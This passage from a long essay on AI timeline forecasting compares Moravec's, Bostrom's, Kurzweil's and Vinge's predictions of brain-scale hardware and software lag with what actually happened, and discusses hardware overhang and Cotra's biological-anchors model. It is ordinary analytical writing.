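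A long halt in the growth of computing power would be a much better test. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate for years, growth in computing power could not be causing the improvement. The view would also look doubtful if a well-staffed laboratory received far more computing power and its algorithms improved no faster than before.

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China come close to the first test. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's similar Llama 3.1 model, even though Meta had better chips. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that algorithms can improve without more hardware. But DeepSeek could read what everyone else had published, and only five of the 17 improvements that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. A fair test would therefore have to restrict computing power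 everywhere at once.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies run an experiment that gives their teams random amounts of staff and computing power. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In the equal-weights formula, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could estimate their team's progress accurately enough to distinguish the two cases. Asking about ten times as many researchers would make the difference much larger, but few managers have experienced such an increase.

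## When machines passed brain-scale computing power, and what AI could do then

Several forecasters estimated the brain's computing power and predicted when computers would match it. Most of those dates have passed, so we can check whether the hardware arrived on time and what AI could do when it did. Nobody has run the experiment of halting the growth of computing power to see whether algorithms would keep improving without it.

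### Moravec's changing dates

In 1976, Moravec thought that matching the brain would take a million computers like the PDP-10, or about 10^12 instructions per second. A small computer almost as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as manufacturers put cheap processors into stoves, televisions and cars, and tenfold in the five years after that. By his estimate, $1 million would buy enough computing power to match the brain by 1986.

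This was much too optimistic. No computer reached 10^12 operations per second until the end of 1996. In his 2004 account of his predictions, Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. At that price, 10^12 operations per second cost about $600,000. The million-dollar machine therefore existed by 2004, but may have been as much as 18 years late.

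Moravec (1978) repeated the ten-year forecast in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an article for the science fiction magazine Analog, suggesting that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) admitted that in the article he had "implausibly" asked somebody to spend billions of dollars on computers that might produce one humanlike machine. In later versions of the article, he allowed twenty years and a computer costing several million dollars.

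In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both forecasts were right. Virginia Tech's machine reached that speed several years before 2010 and cost less than $10 million. In 2017, Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that could perform 1.1×10^13 operations per second. Including a computer to put it in, the total was still close to $1,000.

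In 1998, Moravec raised the estimate again, to 10^14, and expected affordable computers to match it by the 2020s. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimated that personal computers were still a million times too weak and would need another two or three decades.

In 2004, Moravec explained why his estimates had risen. In the 1970s, he compared the number of switching operations in brains and computers. In the 1980s, he instead scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. In the 1990s, he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Each change raised the estimate about tenfold. His predicted date for cheap hardware stayed near 2030 because he also found that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

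His account differs slightly from what he wrote at the time. He recalled the 1988 forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The 1998 preface also gives $10,000, but the forecast in the book was a $1,000 computer by 2030. He left out the supercomputer. He also remembered his first plan as an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars, but in the 1976 essay he had expected $1 million to be enough within ten years.

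### Did he predict human-level AI for 2010?

In the dialogue that opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec says in 1988 that his new book projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Several readers objected, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought Yudkowsky had misread the book.

*Mind Children* gives 2010 only as the date by which a supercomputer would have enough computing power. One of its headings puts human equivalence 40 years away, which would be 2028. Another passage describes a robot that, in half a century, would work alongside people, reason far better than they do, and roughly match them in vision and movement. In the 1998 preface, Moravec summarized *Mind Children* as having "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years.

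Yudkowsky argued in his defence that Moravec should have expected human-level AI as soon as a supercomputer matched the brain. But Moravec thought AI kept pace with the computers researchers ordinarily used, so one sufficiently powerful machine would not be enough. Few researchers could use a $10 million machine. Christiano took Moravec's book to imply human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

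Ten years earlier, Moravec had given 2010 as a date for intelligent machines, but for a different reason. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) divided the evolution of intelligence into three steps of about 300 million years each: from the first neuron to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people. Technology seemed to be taking similar steps every 30 years, with electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected machines with some intelligence by 1980. Another 30-year step would bring "truly smart machines" in 2010.

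Yudkowsky was wrong about the 1988 book. The 1978 prediction failed, but its date came from the spacing of events in evolution, not from a graph of computing power, so its failure has little bearing on whether hardware determines how fast AI progresses.

Yudkowsky also credited Moravec with predicting almost perfectly when a supercomputer would reach 10^13, because Yudkowsky believed this first happened in 2008. It actually happened in 2002, and by 2008 the fastest supercomputer was a hundred times that powerful.

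### Forecasts by Bostrom and Kurzweil

Bostrom forecast when the world's fastest supercomputer would match the brain's computing power. In December 1997 the record was 1.5×10^12 operations per second. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain was about six doublings away, and Bostrom's own upper estimate of 10^17 was sixteen away. Assuming that each doubling would take 12 to 18 months, he predicted that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He warned that Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate, probably couldn't predict much beyond about 2012.

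The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of when cheap computers would match the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's speed at 2×10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this around 2020. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported the forecast that March but misstated the brain's speed as 20 billion calculations per second, a millionth of his figure. Ordinary computers would have passed that speed within a few years.

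Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the requirement slightly, to 10^16, and kept the date. According to a timeline in the German computing magazine Computerwoche, he predicted that computers would be able to simulate the whole brain in 2025 and match the range and subtlety of human intelligence in 2030.

An article from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, reached a later date by the same kind of reasoning. It put a good personal computer of the mid-2000s at about 10^11 and the brain, again, at 10^16. With computing power per dollar growing about 300-fold each decade, closing the gap would take twenty years, and cheap brain-scale hardware would arrive in the late 2020s.

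| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Predicted hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million of computers by 1986 | By 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | By 2004; 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Affordable computer by the 2020s | 2018, using 16-bit numbers |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer: 2004–2008 for the lower figure, 2015–2024 for the upper | 2005; 2018 |
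| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | $1,000 computer around 2020 | Not by 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer in 2020 | Not by 2025 |

Bostrom did best, since both of his ranges contained the right year. Kurzweil was far too optimistic about price. In 2020, a $699 graphics card could perform about 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a hundredth of what he had predicted.

### The years when computers passed each estimate

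The TOP500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It measures how quickly each one solves a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Neural networks don't need that much accuracy, so chip designers have built circuits that handle shorter numbers much faster. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones.

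The table gives the first year in which the top supercomputer passed each level on the TOP500 test. For devices costing roughly $1,000, it uses the manufacturer's maximum speed and price at launch.

| Operations per second | Fastest supercomputer (64-bit) | Device for about $1,000 | What AI could do when the supercomputer arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2002, Earth Simulator | 2017, GTX 1080 Ti (32-bit) | The first Roomba vacuumed floors without making a map of the room |
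| 10^14 | 2005, Blue Gene/L | 2018, RTX 2080 Ti (16-bit) | Five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course |
| 10^15 | 2008, Roadrunner | 2025, RTX 5080 (4-bit) | Phones accepted spoken web searches but often misheard them |
| 10^16 | 2011, K computer | Not by 2025 | IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10^17 | 2018, Summit | Not by 2025 | Google's language model BERT beat the human score on a reading test it had trained for |
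| 10^18 | 2022, Frontier | Not by 2025 | ChatGPT wrote essays and short programs but invented facts |

The dates depend partly on how we measure speed. IBM's ASCI White had a theoretical maximum above 10^13 operations per second in 2000, two years before the Earth Simulator, but it never reached that speed on the TOP500 test. Numerical precision matters more for cheap devices. The RTX 5080 passes 10^15 only with 4-bit numbers, which can take just 16 values, and only if it can skip some multiplications by zero. With 32-bit numbers it reaches 5.6×10^13. None of the forecasters specified a precision, and it isn't obvious which one best corresponds to a signal between brain cells.

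Supercomputers became a thousand times faster between 2002 and 2011, but only a hundred times faster over the next eleven years. The slowdown came at roughly the time Bostrom had warned that the trend might stop being reliable.

Human-level AI did not arrive with any of the supercomputers in the table. When Bostrom updated his paper in October 2005, Blue Gene/L had already passed Moravec's estimate, and he wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. In March 2008 he still saw no major breakthrough. He explained that he had only meant to present the case for superhuman AI by 2033, which he gave less than a 50% chance.

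### Who was using the computers?

These supercomputers are a poor test of what AI researchers could have done with brain-scale hardware, because hardly any AI researchers had access to one. Blue Gene/L belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Bostrom had allowed up to another ten years for AI researchers to get similar machines, and Moravec noted in 2004 that the supercomputers above 10^13 were not available for robotics.

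The estimate of ten years was about right. In 2017, Nvidia sold the DGX-1, an eight-chip machine for AI laboratories, for $149,000. Its maximum speed was nearly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A university group could therefore own a computer that matched Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power that is probably enough to do what the brain does, nine years after Roadrunner first reached the same speed with 64-bit numbers.

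AI had started to improve rapidly before that. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and many researchers switched to neural networks as a result. AlexNet's designers trained it for five or six days on two $500 graphics cards with a combined speed of about 3×10^12 operations per second. That is a third of Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain and a thirtieth of his 1998 one. Researchers therefore didn't have to wait for brain-scale hardware to do the work that led to today's systems. AlexNet could only classify photographs, though, so it doesn't prove that a smaller computer is enough for human-level AI.

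Today's language models don't need an enormous computer to answer one person either. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. At 30 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person types, it uses about

2 × 405 billion × 30 ≈ 2.4×10^13 operations per second.

This is a little above Moravec's 1988 estimate and about a fortieth of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. If language models lack some human abilities, companies could afford to run much larger ones, but would have to train them first.

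### Thirty years of a brain's work

Training can also be compared with the brain by adding up all the operations it performs while a person grows up. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, then over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, a third of that lifetime. Google passed the full amount in 2022 with its language model PaLM, which took about 2.5×10^24. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates about 2×10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes, for GPT-4 and about 5×10^26, or 500 lifetimes, for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025.

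These comparisons depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, a lifetime totals 10^22 operations, and GPT-3 used thirty times that many. If it performs 10^17 per second, a lifetime totals 10^26. GPT-4 used only a fifth of that, but Grok 4 used about five times as many.

GPT-4 knew more facts than any 32-year-old, but it made elementary mistakes in reasoning and couldn't carry out a long project. This is fairly strong evidence that a human lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough for human-level AI with current training methods. It fits Sutskever's view that people learn much more efficiently than current models. But the comparison leaves out evolution, which may have given infants a very good way of learning.

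These figures also leave out failed runs and experiments, so a company's total computation is larger. Final training runs accounted for only a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. If the final run made up the same share of the computation behind GPT-4, the total would be 200 lifetimes.

### Why the forecast is hard to refute

The highest of the usual brain estimates, 10^17, is 10,000 times the lowest, 10^13. Computing power has to double about 13.3 times to grow that much, which takes about 20 years if it doubles every 1.5 years and 33 years if it doubles every 2.5 years.

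The fastest supercomputers crossed the range in 16 years, from 2002 to 2018. Cheap devices are crossing it more slowly. Between the GTX 1080 Ti in 2017 and the RTX 5080 in 2025, the number of 32-bit operations per second that a dollar could buy grew only about 3.5 times, doubling roughly every four years. Even if the pace recovered to a doubling every 1.5 to 2.5 years, a $1,000 device wouldn't reach 10^17 of these operations per second until between 2041 and 2052.

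A prediction that human-level AI will follow soon after brain-scale hardware is hard to refute unless it specifies which estimate of the brain's computing power it uses and how much the computer may cost. Someone who left these open could have pointed to Blue Gene/L if human-level AI had arrived in 2005, and could point to a cheap computer that has just reached 10^17 if it arrives in 2050. They could explain away nearly fifty years of failure by choosing a different estimate or price.

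Anyone who expected human-level AI as soon as the fastest supercomputer reached 10^14 operations per second was wrong in 2005. Moravec's forecast, which depended on affordable computers reaching that speed by the 2020s, looks much better, because AI has improved enormously since cheap devices reached it. The evidence supports his timing better than his mechanism. He expected progress to come from computers that ordinary researchers could afford, but companies trained the most capable models of the 2020s on clusters costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

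In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with the mental abilities of a lizard, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He had estimated that they would need 5,000 MIPS, which an ordinary desktop computer easily exceeded in 2010. By then, households could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but not a robot that could also do the other chores.

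### How close AI is in late 2026

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates the task length at which the model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this "time horizon" at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR later found that a flaw in its statistical method had inflated the results for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

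METR has since begun to run out of long enough tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail half of the 16-hour tasks, and METR's tasks come with clearer instructions and easier ways to check the result than most jobs do, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving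 AI* (2026).

Choosing the question and judging the answer may be harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Whether such systems count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broad human-level ability, depends heavily on the definition. The Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article titled *AGI has arrived* (2026) after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra qualified, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to claim that it did, despite Astra's high score on the foundation's puzzles.

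In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI system would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The institute has also warned that its experts seem to be substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters on the site Metaculus have predicted when "weakly general AI", a much lower standard, will arrive. Their median date in July 2026 was August 2028.

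Human-level AI has not arrived by the forecasters' own definitions, but their deadlines haven't passed. Kurzweil gave 2030 as the date for machines that match the full range and subtlety of human intelligence. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gave 2040 for "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". Today's language models come much closer to human intellectual capabilities than to moving freely.

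## How far software was expected to lag behind hardware

Almost no forecasters expected human-level AI as soon as a fast enough computer appeared. Most predicted it years later, allowing time for researchers to work out what to run on the hardware. The length of this software lag can affect the predicted date as much as the hardware trend does. Someone who expects cheap brain-scale computers in 2020 will predict human-level AI for 2029 if they assume a nine-year lag, and for 2050 if they assume thirty years. But forecasters who plotted decades of computer prices often said little about how they chose the lag.

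Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out an argument that they attributed to Moravec and others. The argument is that computing power greater than the brain's will be cheap within a few decades, that somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within twenty years of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. In a blog post about their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg allowed thirty years instead of twenty, so with cheap hardware by 2040, AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2070. He wrote that critics usually attack the step about software, because people could have amazing hardware without knowing how to run an AI on it.

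### Waiting for neuroscience

Bostrom expected the software to come from studying the brain. In his 1998 paper, he made what he called "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. But he gave reasons for thinking the job might be fairly small.

In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom thought that if the same tissue can learn such different jobs, the cortex may rely on a few general learning rules, perhaps only two or three. Neuroscientists would then have much less to discover than if every ability had its own complicated inborn design. He added that computational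 neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, so another fifteen might bring a great deal of progress.

Bostrom counted his fifteen years for the software from 1997 rather than from the arrival of the hardware, so the lag he expected depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. With the lower estimate of 10^14 operations per second, the software would come four to eight years after the first supercomputer that fast. With the upper estimate of 10^17, it would come three to twelve years before a supercomputer of that speed, and human-level AI would have to wait for the hardware.

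He soon became more cautious. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), he wrote that the time needed for software was harder to analyse rigorously, and he did not estimate it separately. He said only that having everything necessary within fifty years was a possibility to take seriously. Since he expected a supercomputer to reach the upper estimate of the brain's computing power before 2019, that left room for a lag of about thirty years.

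Kurzweil also relied on neuroscience, but he was more confident about the date. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, nine years after he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain. In 2005 he told Forbes that "now the controversy is focused on the algorithms", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005).

Kurzweil responded to that controversy by saying that brain scanners' resolution and the amount of data they produced were doubling every year, and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that he never converted this into a number of years or compared it with the progress of hardware. Annual doubling gives a date only if we know how much data is enough. Researchers would wait ten years if they needed a thousand times as much data as they had, and twenty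 years if they needed a million times as much.

Kurzweil didn't expect ordinary programming to close the gap. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that programmer productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every year. At those rates, over the nine years he expected software to lag behind hardware, a dollar would come to buy about 500 times as much computing power, while programmers would become less than three times as productive.

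The language models that have come closest to human ability did not come from the neuroscience research that Bostrom and Kurzweil were waiting for. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each number in a neural network, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Companies now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Neuroscience could yet matter if Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs an algorithm more like the brain's, but in that case software still lags behind hardware.

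### Waiting for the price to fall

Moravec thought software would keep pace with the computers that researchers could afford. In 1998 he expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match the brain within about ten years, but he didn't expect anyone to tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when there were already millions of "inexpensive original-model humans". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their brains cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

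On this account, human-level AI arrives later than the first supercomputer mostly because prices have to fall, and researchers improve their programs in the meantime. But he sometimes expected the software to take longer. His date of 2040 for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities implies a further lag of roughly ten to twenty years after the hardware becomes affordable.

His economic argument applies better to the thousandth humanlike machine than to the first. As Bostrom noted in 2000, copying an AI costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it. A company that spends $20 million developing the first one therefore gets a program it can sell widely once computers are cheaper, which is a good reason to start early.

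### Software that never arrives

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the hardware trend, but he expected writing the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain.

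Vinge didn't say how much more powerful the hardware would be or how long the wait would last. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. His forecast left up to 28 years for the software if the hardware arrived in 2002, and none if it arrived in 2032.

In notes from 2003, included in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge stood by his range of dates, but he now thought the strongest argument against a singularity was that people might never learn to organize such powerful hardware. He proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in computing power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in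 hardware would produce only linear progress in software.

Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has come with about 15% more training compute. Language models have still improved a great deal through steady progress, though the size of a point depends partly on how the index is defined.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a future in which the necessary software is never developed. Ever larger software projects fail to make use of faster computers, so customers stop wanting faster machines and manufacturers slow hardware development, even though physics would allow further improvement. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

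These forecasts usually extend the hardware trend and add a lag for software. If software failures can stop the hardware trend, the two parts of the forecast aren't independent, which undermines this method. So far, AI companies have instead found enough uses for computing power to spend billions of dollars a year on it.

### When does the lag begin?

Forecasters can measure the software lag from when a supercomputer matches the brain, when a $1,000 computer does, or when somebody can afford enough computation to train a human-level AI. The table compares the lags they assumed with the time that has passed since computers reached each milestone. Kurzweil's supercomputer lag is based on an interview in Computerwoche, in which he expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 operations per second by 2010 and researchers to have a detailed simulation of every brain region by the late 2020s.

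| Starting line | Year reached | Years passed by 2026 | Lag assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, 10^14 operations per second | 2005 | 21 | Bostrom, 1998: 4 to 8 years |
| Supercomputer, 10^16 | 2011 | 15 | Kurzweil: 17 to 19 years |
| Supercomputer, 10^17 | 2018 | 8 | Bostrom, 1998: none, with software ready first |
| $1,000 device, 10^14 | 2018, using 16-bit numbers | 8 | Moravec: roughly 10 to 20 years |
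| $1,000 device, 10^16 | Not by 2025 | Not started | Kurzweil: 9 years |
| Training run of 10^24 operations | 2022 | 4 | None of these forecasters gave one |

Bostrom greatly underestimated how long software would lag behind hardware. The prediction that the software would be ready before a supercomputer reached 10^17 operations per second was also wrong. The lag Moravec expected has not yet ended, and the longer one Kurzweil expected will end between 2028 and 2030.

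The nine-year lag that Kurzweil expected between hardware and software has not begun, because a $1,000 device cannot yet perform 10^16 operations per second. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.5 to 2.5 years from now on, such a device will reach that speed between about 2036 and 2044 with 32-bit numbers, and could reach it between about 2030 and 2033 with 4-bit numbers. If a computer passes his Turing test in 2029, the software will have arrived before the hardware, not nine years after it as he expected. He will still have been right about the date, because his errors about the price of computing and the length of the lag will have cancelled out.

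The last row is based on the amount of computation a brain performs in about 32 years, if Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second is right. This is probably the most relevant starting point for measuring the lag in today's AI, because companies build their models by training them. Measured from 2022, the lag is only four years so far, which seems to fit much better with the view that hardware limits progress.

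However, this starting point became popular only after researchers had seen what large training runs could do. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the lag will be 25 years if measured from the first supercomputer to reach 10^14 operations per second, 12 years from the first cheap device that fast, or eight years from the first training run of 10^24 operations. Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training, instead of assuming a fixed lag.

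### Hardware overhang

While researchers look for the right algorithm, computers keep getting cheaper. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, she argued, then by the time somebody designed the software, there might be enough hardware to run AI far faster than human thought. Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team has a powerful new algorithm, depends on this hardware overhang. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser returned to the argument in 2012.

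Suppose a computer that can do the brain's work costs $1,000 when the lag begins, and the price halves every 2.5 years. A twenty-year lag contains eight halvings, so the price falls by a factor of

2^(20/2.5) = 2^8 = 256,

to about $4. At the beginning of the lag, $1 million would have bought enough computers to run 1,000 copies of the program, if anyone had known how to write it. On the day somebody finds the algorithm, the same money can run 256,000 copies.

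| Length of the lag | Copies for the same money if prices halve every 2.5 years | If prices halve every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 times as many | 6 times as many |
| 20 years | 256 times | 32 times |
| 30 years | 4,096 times | 181 times |

The four-year column is closer to how the price of 32-bit computing on graphics cards changed between 2017 and 2025. Both columns assume the company can buy chips at the old price, although its competitors will want them too. People can measure an overhang in chess by running modern programs on old computers.

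Sandberg contrasted this with a world where hardware is the bottleneck, so the first human-level AI needs nearly the largest computer its developers can afford. If running one copy costs them $100 million, they will have to wait 2.5 years before the same money buys enough hardware for two. He concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI to arrive early and speed up progress gradually at first, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and have sudden effects. He found it hard to make a coherent case for AI that arrives late but changes things gradually.

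He considered a late, sudden arrival dangerous because societies would be unprepared and the first developers would have an incentive to neglect safety. One response would be to slow chip development until the software was ready, but he doubted anyone would want to. Another would be to work harder on brain emulation, scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. If emulation worked while computers were still expensive, there would be little spare hardware. But if slow progress in neuroscience delayed it for decades, emulation would also arrive with an overhang of spare hardware.

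### Would the copies speed up research?

Shulman and Sandberg explained the lag by arguing that discoveries often have to happen in order. According to Sandberg, hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, yet AI had improved much less. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten, because they would have to design experiments and wait for the results before they knew what to try next.

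The same problem would limit 256,000 copies of an AI researcher. Running fewer copies at a higher speed would shorten their thinking time, but an experiment that takes a month would still take a month. So if the lag was long because experiments had to be done one after another, the same constraint should slow AI research after the lag ends. The overhang could still have sudden effects on other work. For example, hundreds of thousands of cheap AI accountants could take on different clients without waiting for one another.

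### A wasteful first version

The example also assumes that the first algorithm is as efficient as the brain estimate implies. But Bostrom argued in 1998 that Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would be enough only if programmers could replace each group of about a thousand neurons with something simpler. They might not know how to do that until they had built a working brain neuron by neuron, which Bostrom thought would take 10^17 operations per second.

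If the first program needs a thousand times as much computing power as the efficient one, a 256-fold fall in prices won't offset the difference. On the day of the discovery, one copy would need about $3,900 of hardware instead of $4. More detailed simulations would cost much more. In 2005, Bostrom described the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a small cortical column of 10,000 neurons, about as complex as a rat's. Simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2×10^19 operations per second, or 200,000 times Moravec's estimate.

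A wasteful first version might only delay the overhang. Once programmers had a working AI, they could find out which parts were unnecessary, perhaps with the AI's help. If they made it a thousand times more efficient within a year, the 256,000 copies would arrive a year late. But if they needed a computer powerful enough to run the wasteful version in order to discover it, they would have been waiting for hardware during at least part of the supposed software lag.

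### What training leaves over

Training could also use up the spare hardware. If an AI has to learn from an enormous training run, its developers may need every chip they can afford to produce the first working copy. In that case, a small team that couldn't afford the training run couldn't build a human-level AI, even if computers able to run one were cheap.

When training ends, however, the developers still have the chips. Training that takes 10^26 operations over 100 days, for example, requires computers that perform about 1.2×10^19 operations per second. If each copy of the finished AI needs 10^15 operations per second, the same computers could run almost 12,000 copies, provided they have enough memory and work as efficiently as in training.

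*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives an example that starts with 30,000 AIs, each as capable as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. A developer could run that many copies as soon as training finished, even if the algorithm had been known for years and only the hardware to train it had been lacking. Sandberg overlooked this when he contrasted gradual and sudden arrivals, because he considered the computing power needed to run the first AI but not the much larger amount needed to train it.

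## The 2020 forecast that counted algorithms as extra computing power

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a program as capable as a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when computers would be fast enough to run one. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

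Her model also combined hardware and algorithms in a single calculation. An algorithm that halves the computation a task needs has the same effect on what a company can train as doubling its computing power. Multiplying computing power by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which rises with better chips, more spending or better algorithms.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise the amount a company could afford. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

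### Millions of years of practice

Cotra based the size of the model on Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She multiplied it by ten, to 10^16 FLOP/s, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were cruder than the brain's. She then used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to calculate that such a model would have about 3×10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had.

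She then calculated the training compute with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, which is the time it takes to do the work a person would do in a second, however fast the hardware runs. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of attempts the model needs to learn from. α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many attempts.

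H is the horizon, the length of time the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that is learning to run a company might have to wait a year. A horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much computing power. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

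Her median estimate of the training compute ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. Even the lower figure would give the model 10^15 subjective seconds of practice, or about 32 million years.

Cotra made three versions of this calculation and also estimated the requirement from biology in three other ways. She gave each of the six "anchors" a probability of being roughly right.

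| Anchor | What training would take | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs in about 30 years, 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 30% |
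| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since they first evolved | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors | 10% |

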